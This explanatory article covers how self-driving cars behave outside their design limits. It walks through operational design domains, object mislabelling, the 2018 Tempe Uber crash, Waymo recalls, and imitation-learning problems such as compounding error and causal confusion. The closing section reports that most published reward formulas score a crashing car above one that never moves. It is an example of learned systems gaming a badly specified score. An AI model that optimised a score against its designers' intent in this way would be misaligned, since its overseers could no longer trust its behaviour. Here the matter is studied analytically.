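# Self-driving cars in rare and unforeseen conditions: how learned behaviour can exceed its design limits

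## What limits do designers set on a self-driving car?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can steer, accelerate and brake for itself over a whole journey. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive the car without a human driver. Neural networks that steer a vehicle from camera images are older than modern deep learning, and Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, started in 2009 as a project inside Google. The biggest change since then is that models now learn most of the driving skill from data, whereas engineers used to write it as rules. Because nobody wrote down much of what the cars do, designers rely on limits around the models, which set where the car may drive, how it should behave there and which version may go on the road.

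SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation by level. At Level 2 or below, a human driver must supervise the car all the time, even when the system can handle a complete city trip, as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) does the driving. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a study from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), uses "automated vehicle" only for Level 4 and above, where the car needs no human help with the driving inside its design conditions.

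Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, operate at Level 4. Their fleets are small compared with ordinary traffic but are growing quickly. Two Waymo recalls in November 2026 each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the company's whole fleet (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, and WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, though that count may include vehicles other than taxis (Huxiu, *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？*, 2026). These three fleets total about 9,000 vehicles. Including Tesla, Zoox and Baidu's Apollo Go, which was active in 30 cities by October, would raise the total, and excluding any cars that still carry a safety operator would lower it.

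### How the car gets past a parked van

Suppose a delivery van has stopped on a two-way street with its hazard lights on, half blocking the lane. To get by, a self-driving car has to cross the centre line, and another car is coming the other way. In the classical design, the task passes through a chain of separate software modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes stage by stage.

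In the first stage, perception, the software takes readings many times a second from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses). It turns them into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a stationary van 10 metres ahead and a car 110 metres ahead in the other lane, approaching at 13 metres a second. Neural networks do most of this conversion, because nobody can write explicit rules for recognising a van from pixels. A stored map supplies the lanes and the centre line.

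The car then predicts what the van and the oncoming driver will do. The van might be unloading or about to pull out, and its door might open. The oncoming driver might hold speed or slow down to let the car through. Models trained on recorded traffic forecast the next several seconds, often as a set of possible futures with a probability for each.

The planner then chooses the path and speed, and this is where the difference between a hand-written system and a learned one matters most. Suppose the manoeuvre takes up 30 metres of the oncoming lane at 6 metres a second, which is 5 seconds. The oncoming car covers 65 metres in that time, so the two would meet if they started 95 metres apart. An engineer who wants a 2-second margin adds another 26 metres and writes a rule that the car may pull out only if the oncoming car is more than 121 metres away. At 110 metres the car waits. Anyone can read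 that rule, test it at 120 and 122 metres, and change it.

When a planner is trained by imitation learning, which teaches a model to copy recorded human driving, no line of code sets the smallest gap in traffic it will pull into. The planner tends to accept the kind of gap that human drivers accepted in the recordings, and its threshold, if it has a single one, lies somewhere in millions of numerical weights. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model drives by trial and error, mostly in simulation, and training adjusts it to raise a numerical score for such things as safety margins and smoothness. Developers write at least part of the scoring rule by hand, but the model learns the behaviour that earns a high score through training.

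The last step is control, which converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. A controller repeatedly compares the car's position with the path and corrects the difference. This is old and well-understood engineering, and a fixed, hand-written controller can do it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research literature, finds that most recent models no longer steer directly but output a path for a controller to follow. This is attractive because software can check a path for collisions or for leaving the road before the car moves, which is hard to do with a steering command alone.

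In late 2026, perception and prediction are learned almost everywhere, and planning is increasingly learned too. The remaining hand-written code is mostly in control and in the checks around the model. Companies differ in how far they have gone. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the turning point to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's system replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single trained network that turns camera input into driving commands. Engineers call this an end-to-end model. The term also covers single networks that turn sensor data into a planned path.

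Waymo has taken a middle course. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large, jointly trained model that perceives, predicts and proposes paths, and a separate onboard layer that checks each path. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), also from Waymo, that layer uses AI too, but it tests paths against hard physical constraints and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that comparison, and outsiders can check little of it. Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey where the makers had published too little technical detail to compare them.

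Designers move away from rules because of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. If there were 1,000 such kinds, each turning up once in a million miles, a car would meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would wait an average of a century for any particular one, but a fleet that covers millions of miles a week would meet most of them within days. Waymo writes of "the one in a million events we navigate on a weekly basis".

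Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that engineers cannot write a rule for every rare situation, because the list is effectively endless. A learned model does not need a rule for each one. But situations that are rare on the road are also rare in the recordings it learns from, and Nebot and Berrio Perez concede that imitation alone struggles with them. They also claim that end-to-end systems do handle rare situations, based on what they call early operational evidence.

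### Four limits, and how a car can break each one alone

A learned planner's rules aren't written down for anyone to read, so designers and regulators work with limits around it. Four of these are easily confused: the conditions in which the car may drive, the way it should behave there, the data its models learned from, and the exact version of the car that the safety evidence covers. For example, a robotaxi might serve the surface streets of one city, day and night, in any weather short of snow or dense fog. It can break any one of the four limits while staying within the other three.

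**The operational design domain (ODD)** is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. Designers write it in ordinary words and can change it quickly. Waymo allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas until November 2026, when it paused all freeway trips, as Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The pause removed those freeways from the ODD, although the roads had not changed.

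If thick fog rolls in halfway through a trip, the robotaxi slows down and spends half a minute finding a safe place to stop, as its designers intended. Even if its training data included hours of fog and its software is the approved release, it is driving outside its ODD for that half minute.

**The behavioural specification** requires the car to obey traffic law, keep certain distances and give way to certain vehicles. If the car cannot continue safely, it must reach a stable, stopped state, called the minimal risk condition. Some of these requirements are in the law and others are the company's own.

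A car can fail to behave as its designers intended even in familiar surroundings. In 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too early, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle-safety regulator. The same fault could occur on a dry street in the middle of the service area, even if the training data included thousands of similar buses and the car was running the released software as installed.

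**The training distribution** is the range and frequency of situations in the data from which a model learned. Frequency matters as much as range, because a model trained on ten thousand parked vans and three horse-drawn carts will learn less about carts than about vans. An input unlike the training data is out-of-distribution (OOD), whether or not it lies inside the ODD. Some authors also use "OOD detection" to mean detecting that the car has left its ODD.

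*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) depicts the operational design domain (ODD) as a small region inside the larger region of the real world. The model approximates the ODD using whatever data the developers could collect, so it leaves parts of the ODD uncovered. A robotaxi might enter one of these gaps when two people carry a large mirror across a sunny street in the middle of its service area. The lidar returns and camera images show a piece of street that is not there. If the car stops and lets them cross, it has behaved to specification, inside its ODD and in its approved version, on an input its training did not prepare it for.

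The mismatch can occur even without odd objects. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), which people describe by weather, road features and traffic, from the distribution of the sensor data. An ODD entry such as "urban street, daylight, no rain" covers both flat noon light and a low winter sun glaring off wet asphalt, but those two scenes may have little in common to a network that works on pixels. The training data also extends beyond the ODD. For example, a company may have many freeway recordings even though freeways are outside the ODD for its driverless trips.

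**The approved configuration** is the software, hardware, maps and operating limits for which the company gathered its safety evidence and received permission. If a depot loads next month's software onto a robotaxi by mistake, the car is outside its approved configuration, even if it drives well all day on its usual streets in ordinary conditions, because the safety evidence behind the permission is for a different version.

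Self-driving cars with different operating limits can look identical from the pavement. After a Waymo car failed to handle a flooded road in April 2026, an interim remedy changed operating limits and maps, which would not have altered the cars' appearance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) therefore defines the recalled equipment by date, as two generations of automated driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall (2026) put the number potentially affected at 3,791.

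The limits differ most in how easily anyone can check them. Comparing version numbers settles whether the car is in its approved configuration. A digital boundary and a weather feed usually show whether it is within its ODD, though fog has no exact edge. Checking the specification is harder because it means judging the car's conduct, as traffic courts do with human drivers. Nobody defined a boundary for the training distribution. Developers can count the vans in their data, but they cannot list everything the data lacks, and the car gives no reliable sign when it encounters something missing. A car can stay within all four limits and still crash, because another driver runs a red light or because the specification itself was wrong. Developers therefore need a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

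### What the car has learned, and when

In the development processes described by Waymo and by Nebot and Berrio Perez, a planner's learning happens outside the car and finishes before that version reaches the road, so the car does not improve as it drives, the way a new driver does. Training fixes the model's weights, the company installs a copy in each car, and the copy responds to the sensor data. If a car waits behind a van on Monday but passes a similar one on Tuesday, the reason may be that the gap in traffic was a few metres longer, not that the car learned anything overnight.

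An over-the-air update, new software sent to cars already on the road, changes what the car has learned. At Waymo, an automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and other software generates better alternatives as training data. Waymo then tests the retrained model in simulation and releases it once the company's safety review has cleared it. Every car that receives the update may then treat the parked van differently than it did the day before, and its behaviour can also change in situations that the retraining was not meant to affect.

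A car that learned while driving would change its own weights, for example after a near miss. Two cars that were identical in the morning would differ by evening, and the morning version's test results would no longer apply to either. Neither published process includes learning while driving. The possibility still concerns regulators, and ITF wants public authorities to guarantee that AI systems are sufficiently explainable, "even more so when self-learning AI tools are used".

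A map update can change how a car drives even when the model's weights stay the same. Waymo updates its maps continuously and uses them as an input alongside the sensors, so a car may take a different path past the same van because someone has redrawn the kerb on the map.

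## Why do self-driving cars misread unfamiliar scenes?

A self-driving car's perception software labels the objects it finds, and the car relies on those labels to predict what each object will do. The software can mislabel an unfamiliar object, and the car may then follow a bad path even though every sensor works and the planner responds sensibly to its input.

### How an unknown object gets a confident label

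Most detectors pick each label from a list that developers fixed before training. These lists can be very short. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) uses two public datasets: the Waymo Open Dataset, which has three object types (vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist), and nuScenes, which has ten. A company's own cars may use a longer list, but every list leaves something out. Developers often rely on the "closed-world assumption", which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* defines as the assumption that the data in training, testing and driving all come from the same distribution.

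Suppose a sofa has fallen off a lorry, and the detector has only the labels vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. The network computes a raw score for each label, say 4, 1 and 0.5. The softmax function then converts the scores into percentages by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For "vehicle" that gives 54.60 divided by 58.97, or 92.6%. The table compares the sofa with an ordinary car half hidden by a hedge, again with invented scores.

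| Label | Sofa: raw score | Sofa: percentage | Half-hidden car: raw score | Half-hidden car: percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 4 | 92.6% | 9 | 92.6% |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 4.6% | 6 | 4.6% |
| Cyclist | 0.5 | 2.8% | 5.5 | 2.8% |

The sofa is a much worse match for "vehicle" than the car is, yet their percentages are identical. Adding 5 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number, which cancels out. The 92.6% measures how far "vehicle" outscores the other labels, not how familiar the object is, so engineers have developed separate methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs.

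An extra "other" label is of limited help because the network learns it from examples too, so it works best on the kinds of odd object already in the training data. Developers still have to decide how the car should treat an object it cannot identify. Some detectors score each label independently, so all the scores can be low at once. When that happens, the software usually discards the object as background, which may be worse than labelling it a vehicle.

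Real perception systems show this misplaced confidence. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, examined 1,118 hours of driving data from the ride-hailing company Lyft. About 2.1% of the tracked objects changed label while the car was observing them. Most of the changes were to or from "unknown", but 14,500 objects switched from one known label to another. In one scene, the label of a nearby car in the middle of a junction changed to "pedestrian". Even so, the system nearly always assigned almost all the probability to a single label. Taking a majority vote of the labels over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the switches, so most of these errors were not momentary.

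That was an older system, but the problem persists in newer research models. In *ProOOD*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) show a model from their earlier work labelling a piece of clothing as a bicyclist. They attribute the error to poor calibration on rare classes, which made up less than 2% of the samples in one standard dataset.

### From a wrong label to a wrong forecast

A single detection from a camera or an ordinary lidar gives an object's position but not its speed. A tracker therefore links detections over time to work out speed and direction. If the software treats an object as new whenever its label changes, it discards that history, and the object's motion becomes unknown again.

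The forecaster combines an object's past movement with assumptions based on its label. Cars can't slide sideways and mostly follow lanes, whereas pedestrians can step in any direction. Ivanovic and colleagues gave a forecasting model the same car labelled as a car and as a pedestrian. The forecast was reasonable with the correct label, but the "pedestrian" label sharply widened the range of predicted movements, enough to make the self-driving car suddenly change its path.

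The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A person crossing a road at 1.4 metres a second covers 7 metres, about the width of two lanes, in 5 seconds. If the software labels that person a vehicle, it may forecast travel along the lane with no sideways movement. It also forecasts no sideways movement if it labels the person an unknown stationary object. In both cases, the car's own lane appears clear until the person has nearly reached it.

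### The Tempe crash, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental ADS, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

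| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
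| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The radar detected Herzberg early enough, when the car was about 107 metres away. But every change of label erased her tracking history, and the forecast went back to "stationary". When the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would follow her lane like other traffic. It didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car until the last second and a half before impact.

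Uber's design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software assigned an expected goal to vehicles and bicycles, but not to pedestrians away from a crosswalk or to "other" objects. It treated "other" objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the way. It could still use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict a crossing, but only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

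This event was foreseeable, and the scene was unfamiliar to the car mainly because of what its developers had left out. Uber's test operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block and had been trained for this. The road was dry and lit, and the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The car was inside its operational design domain, and a person walking a bicycle across the road is an ordinary sight in a city.

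The system planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible. The car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19 metres a second, and had about 23 metres left. It would have needed about 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for situations like this because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard, unless the operator took over first. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

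The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's design allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would not have slowed the car much. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The failure of the early forecasts mattered more than the delay, because gentle braking would still have been enough when the car made them.

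The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the software. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's automated driving system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with that braking active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

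After the crash, Uber changed the tracker to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision, and raised the limit on brake build-up to 20 metres per second cubed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software, which labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers already knew, and the new software contained other changes.

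### Two collisions with one pickup, 2023

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, nobody was hurt, and neither Waymo car had a passenger.

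Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup, which led the software to mispredict the pickup's motion. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) adds that the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned at a significant angle and that the pickup persistently failed to line up behind the truck. Neither document specifies the forecast. Vehicles normally go where their wheels and bodywork point, so the software may have expected the pickup to move out of the lane.

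The pickup did not move the way a vehicle of its shape usually does, because another vehicle was towing it. Waymo's account gives no indication that the detector missed the pickup or mislabelled it. Adding more labels would have helped only if they included something like "pickup under tow" and the forecaster had learned how a towed pickup moves.

Two human drivers might well have judged the strange load differently, but two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, and the second car had received no fix after the first collision. Waymo began installing one nine days later and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024, before it filed the recall in February. An update can also make forecasting software worse, as happened with the changed prediction method behind the school-bus recall in NHTSA's files.

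### Forecasting with more than one label

Uber's repaired tracker keeps an object's history but still assigns it only one label at a time. Ivanovic and colleagues proposed passing all the label probabilities to the forecaster instead. If the detector gives 55% to "bicycle" and 40% to "pedestrian", the forecaster can then allow for both kinds of movement.

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, tested the idea with a planner in closed-loop traffic simulations, where the car's actions change what it sees next. With forecasts 8 seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 out of 1 using the forecaster designed for label probabilities and 0.55 using a similar forecaster that ignored labels. With 3-second forecasts, the gap was smaller, at 0.72 to 0.64.

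The result supports the idea less strongly than it appears to. The driving scenarios came from nuPlan, a dataset that contains no label probabilities, so the better forecaster could not use its main advantage in the test. Shah and colleagues attribute its better performance to more realistic estimates of its own uncertainty. A very simple method that assumes everyone keeps the same speed and direction scored 0.72 at 8 seconds, far better than the forecaster that ignored labels.

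### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can also avoid an object without knowing what it is. Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates which contain something. The sofa would fill a block of voxels however the car labelled it, and the planner could steer around them. Lidar and radar help because they measure distance directly. Combining their readings with camera images, known as sensor fusion, makes the car less likely to miss a solid object.

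But the car must still estimate how the object is moving. In 2018, Uber's test car combined data from lidar, radar and cameras. It detected Herzberg in good time but then treated her as stationary. An occupancy map of a single moment would not have shown her movement either, which is why some newer systems also estimate the motion of each voxel.

Many research models also give every occupied voxel a label from a fixed list, which brings back the original problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) measured how well such a model could separate unknown objects from known ones. It scored 65.5% on AuROC, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Counting detections within 1.2 metres, it scored 31.83% on a stricter measure that penalises false alarms more heavily when unknown objects are rare. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues improved the stricter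 measure by 19.34 percentage points over a baseline, a large gain that still leaves many errors. These scores measure how well a model recognises that an object is unknown. A voxel with the wrong label is still marked as occupied, so a planner that avoids all occupied voxels may be safer than the scores suggest.

Other researchers train detectors to find any object without sorting objects into types. In *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025), such a detector found more of the new objects than existing detectors did. Its recall, the share of objects it found, was 13.5% higher than that of a detector with a fixed list of types and 16% higher than that of one that accepts new names. However, much of the testing used scans of rooms, and a chair in an office is easier to detect than a cable across a road at night.

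Test data from real roads is scarce. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) released what they believe is the first public dataset of unexpected road objects with detailed 3D labels and both lidar and camera data. The existing models they adapted did not perform well on it. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) still reports only a few such lidar datasets, and adds to them by inserting computer-generated objects into real scans.

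Waymo's later recalls show that even cars with all three types of sensor can misjudge obstacles. In May 2024 one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that such a collision could happen when the perception system gave a pole a "low damage score" and the map showed no hard road edge beside it. A car needs such a score because it should drive over a paper bag but not into a post. It therefore has to judge what an object is made of, or at least what hitting it would do, even if it never identifies the object.

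Self-driving cars have also hit thin barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation that same month after reports of 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, some involving gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes the collisions to either how its system detected the object or how it responded, but doesn't say which applied in each case. It reports that software released in November 2024 made such collisions much less likely, but gives no rate.

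### Giving the detector more names

Open-vocabulary detection lets developers extend the otherwise fixed list of object categories. It uses models that have learned to match pictures with words from large numbers of captioned images. A developer can add "sofa" to the list by typing the word, without collecting and labelling thousands of images of sofas.

*Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) points out that these detectors still choose from a vocabulary the user supplies, and that the usual tests only measure how well their labels match it. If the user leaves out "sofa", the detector may label a sofa as a "trailer".

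The tests also count some common objects as novel. *Towards Open-Vocabulary Multimodal 3D Object Detection with Attributes* (2025) creates one set of "novel" classes by leaving trucks, buses, motorcycles and traffic cones out of the 3D training labels. These are among the most common things on a road, and the image-and-text models were probably trained on many examples of them. Performance still drops on novel classes. *NOVA* (2026), a method for tracking objects with open vocabularies, raised a standard tracking score for novel classes on nuScenes from 2.20 to 22.41, where a perfect score is 100. In another test, a related score was 68.17 for familiar classes and 22.95 for novel ones. A car that used such a tracker would still lose or confuse many new objects.

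Published scores can hide some of these errors. Some tests give the detector only the names of things in the scene, so it cannot mistake a cone for something that isn't there. *OV3D-Bench* (2026) criticises this practice and argues that a single overall score overstates how well these detectors cope with new categories. It scores location and naming separately, and checks whether rewording a prompt changes the results.

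Better labels would help with the sofa but not with every unfamiliar object. *OpenAD* (2024), a benchmark of 2,000 driving scenes, contains 6,597 objects that the original datasets had left unlabelled. Some are rare, such as open manholes and tangled wires on the ground. Others are common objects in unusual forms, such as bicycles hanging from the backs of cars. "Bicycle" is the correct label for these, but a forecasting system that predicts they will move separately from the car will be wrong, as Waymo's was about the pickup.

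## How do learned planners come to drive in ways nobody programmed?

A self-driving car can drive badly even when its perception software interprets the scene correctly. Its planner learns from recorded human driving, and often from a score as well, but neither fully describes the driving that designers want, so a planner can do well on both and still behave oddly in traffic. This can happen when small copying errors build up, the planner relies on the wrong cue, the score leaves something out, or two reasonable goals conflict.

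### Small errors that build up

Suppose a planner steers slightly wide on a bend and ends up 30 centimetres nearer the kerb than human drivers normally go. The recordings contain few examples from that position, so its next decision is less reliable and may take the car nearer still. Engineers call this compounding error. It happens because a planner's mistakes change its later inputs, whereas a network's mistake in labelling one photograph has no effect on the next. These mistakes can take a planner outside its training distribution even on a familiar street in fine weather.

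Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast a planner's mistakes can add up over a drive. Let T be the number of decisions in the drive, and let ε be the probability that the planner chooses differently from the expert in a situation the expert encountered. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the expected total penalty for a planner that simply copies the expert is at most εT² higher than the expert's. The bound grows with the square of T because a first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, which gives it a probability of about εT, and the planner may then get everything wrong for up to T steps.

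Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The planner drives, and an expert gives the right action for each situation it gets into. Developers add those answers to the training data, retrain the planner and repeat. The data then cover the planner's own mistakes as well as the expert's good driving. The bound falls to uεT, where ε is now the error rate in situations the planner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

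A planner that makes ten decisions a second for one minute makes 600 decisions, so T = 600. If it gets one decision in 10,000 wrong, ε = 0.0001. The bound is then 0.0001 × 600² = 36 for plain copying, and 0.0001 × 600 = 0.06 with the expert's corrections and u = 1.

Both figures are upper bounds, and a real planner may make far fewer than 36 mistakes. But some problems do show this kind of growth. Ross and colleagues quote an example in which each prediction builds on the previous one, and its formula gives about 17 mistakes for the same values. The 0.06 is optimistic because it assumes u = 1, meaning the expert could correct any mistake immediately. If a mistake can cause five seconds of trouble, u is 50 and the bound is 3. If nobody can recover from it, u can reach 600, which raises the bound to 36. DAgger's own guarantee also adds a constant to this bound.

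Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no harm. On a real road, letting a half-trained planner drift towards the kerb is dangerous, and a human would have to give the right steering for thousands of moments without holding the wheel. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human with a second neural network. This teacher learned by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator that gave it exact positions instead of camera images. The end-to-end model then drove through simulated scenes rebuilt from real recordings, and the teacher provided a better path from each place the model reached. On 441 scenes held out for testing, the overall score rose from 26.5% to 41.8% for one model, TransFuser, and from 3.9% to 37.1% for another, VaVAM.

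The same experiments show that a model can copy human driving more closely and still drive worse. After extra training by plain imitation, TransFuser's average distance from the human path over three seconds fell from 4.34 metres to 0.60 metres, but its driving score fell from 26.5% to 12.8%. VaVAM improved on both measures after the same training, so the effect depends on the model.

Later theory has made plain copying look both better and worse than it did in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that its total error can grow in proportion to T rather than T², even without corrections. Their method penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the expert's action. The sum of these penalties over a drive measures how probable the model makes the entire drive, so training controls whole drives and not just the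 average step. The proof requires a single network that makes all the decisions and is capable of matching the expert exactly, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers vary, and for such experts the paper found that growth with T² can again be unavoidable.

This proof does not cover continuous actions such as steering. A model can only approximate a steering angle, whereas it can match a discrete choice like "turn left" exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions, the error on the road can be exponentially larger than the error in training. An error that grew by 1% at every step, for example, would be about 390 times larger after 600 steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. In a simulation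 built to be difficult, doing nothing worked better than every learned policy they tried.

The result describes the worst case for models that respond smoothly and predictably to the current situation alone. Simchowitz and colleagues found that two popular techniques help. The first is to commit the model to several actions at a time, and the second is to use a diffusion model, which draws each action from a learned range of plausible ones. A driving model that outputs a path several seconds long resembles the first technique, but the car usually follows only the start of the path before replanning, which probably loses some of the benefit. Simple copying also keeps the error small if the expert's data spread widely enough around the normal path, which is a good reason to record drivers recovering from awkward positions.

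### Copying the wrong cue

A planner trained by imitation learns to use whatever helps it predict the driver's next action, including things that don't influence the driver. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an almost perfect sign of braking, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so a model that waits for the light doesn't brake. A model trained with the dashboard covered has less information but drives better, because it has to rely on what it sees on the road, such as a pedestrian ahead.

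Testing on more recordings does not expose this error, because the light predicts braking in those recordings too. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two models of the same design, one of which also received the car's past positions. That model predicted the recorded driver's actions better, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had almost twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

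A learned planner can come to rely on the car's past motion because drivers mostly keep doing what they are already doing. At ten records a second, a car that waits 30 seconds at a red light produces about 300 records, and repeating the previous action is correct in nearly all of them, except when the light turns green. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, describes two well-known problems that result from this reliance. In the inertia problem, a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a model that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action.

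Researchers disagree about the cause, and some blame the feedback that makes errors compound and deny that causal confusion is a separate problem. The two explanations overlap, because a false cue does harm only once the model's own driving breaks the link between the cue and the right action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* calls the problem a standing hazard under either name, because each case has so far needed its own fix or the general but demanding remedy of asking an expert, as DAgger does.

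Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, found a recent example while adapting a published planner to a new vehicle for Toyota's North American research arm. The planner received the car's current acceleration as an input. In the recordings, this value showed when the driver had started to brake, so the planner learned to slow down in response to the value instead of the scene. The researchers showed this by changing the acceleration while keeping the camera images the same. In retraining, they set the acceleration to zero in half the examples and added random noise to it in the rest, so that the planner could no longer rely on it.

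That test works when engineers already suspect a particular input. de Haan and colleagues proposed a more general search, in which one network learns a version of the policy for every possible assumption about which inputs matter. To choose between versions, engineers either ask an expert to judge the situations where they disagree most, or let the versions drive and compare the results. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ versions, more than a million for 20 inputs. The versions don't have to be trained separately, but engineers must be able to switch each input on and off individually, and raw camera images aren't divided into such inputs.

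### Scores that leave something out

Reinforcement learning lets a planner learn from the results of its own actions, but someone has to express good driving as a number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tested published scoring formulas by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine formulas that allowed the calculation, seven gave the car that crashed the higher total.

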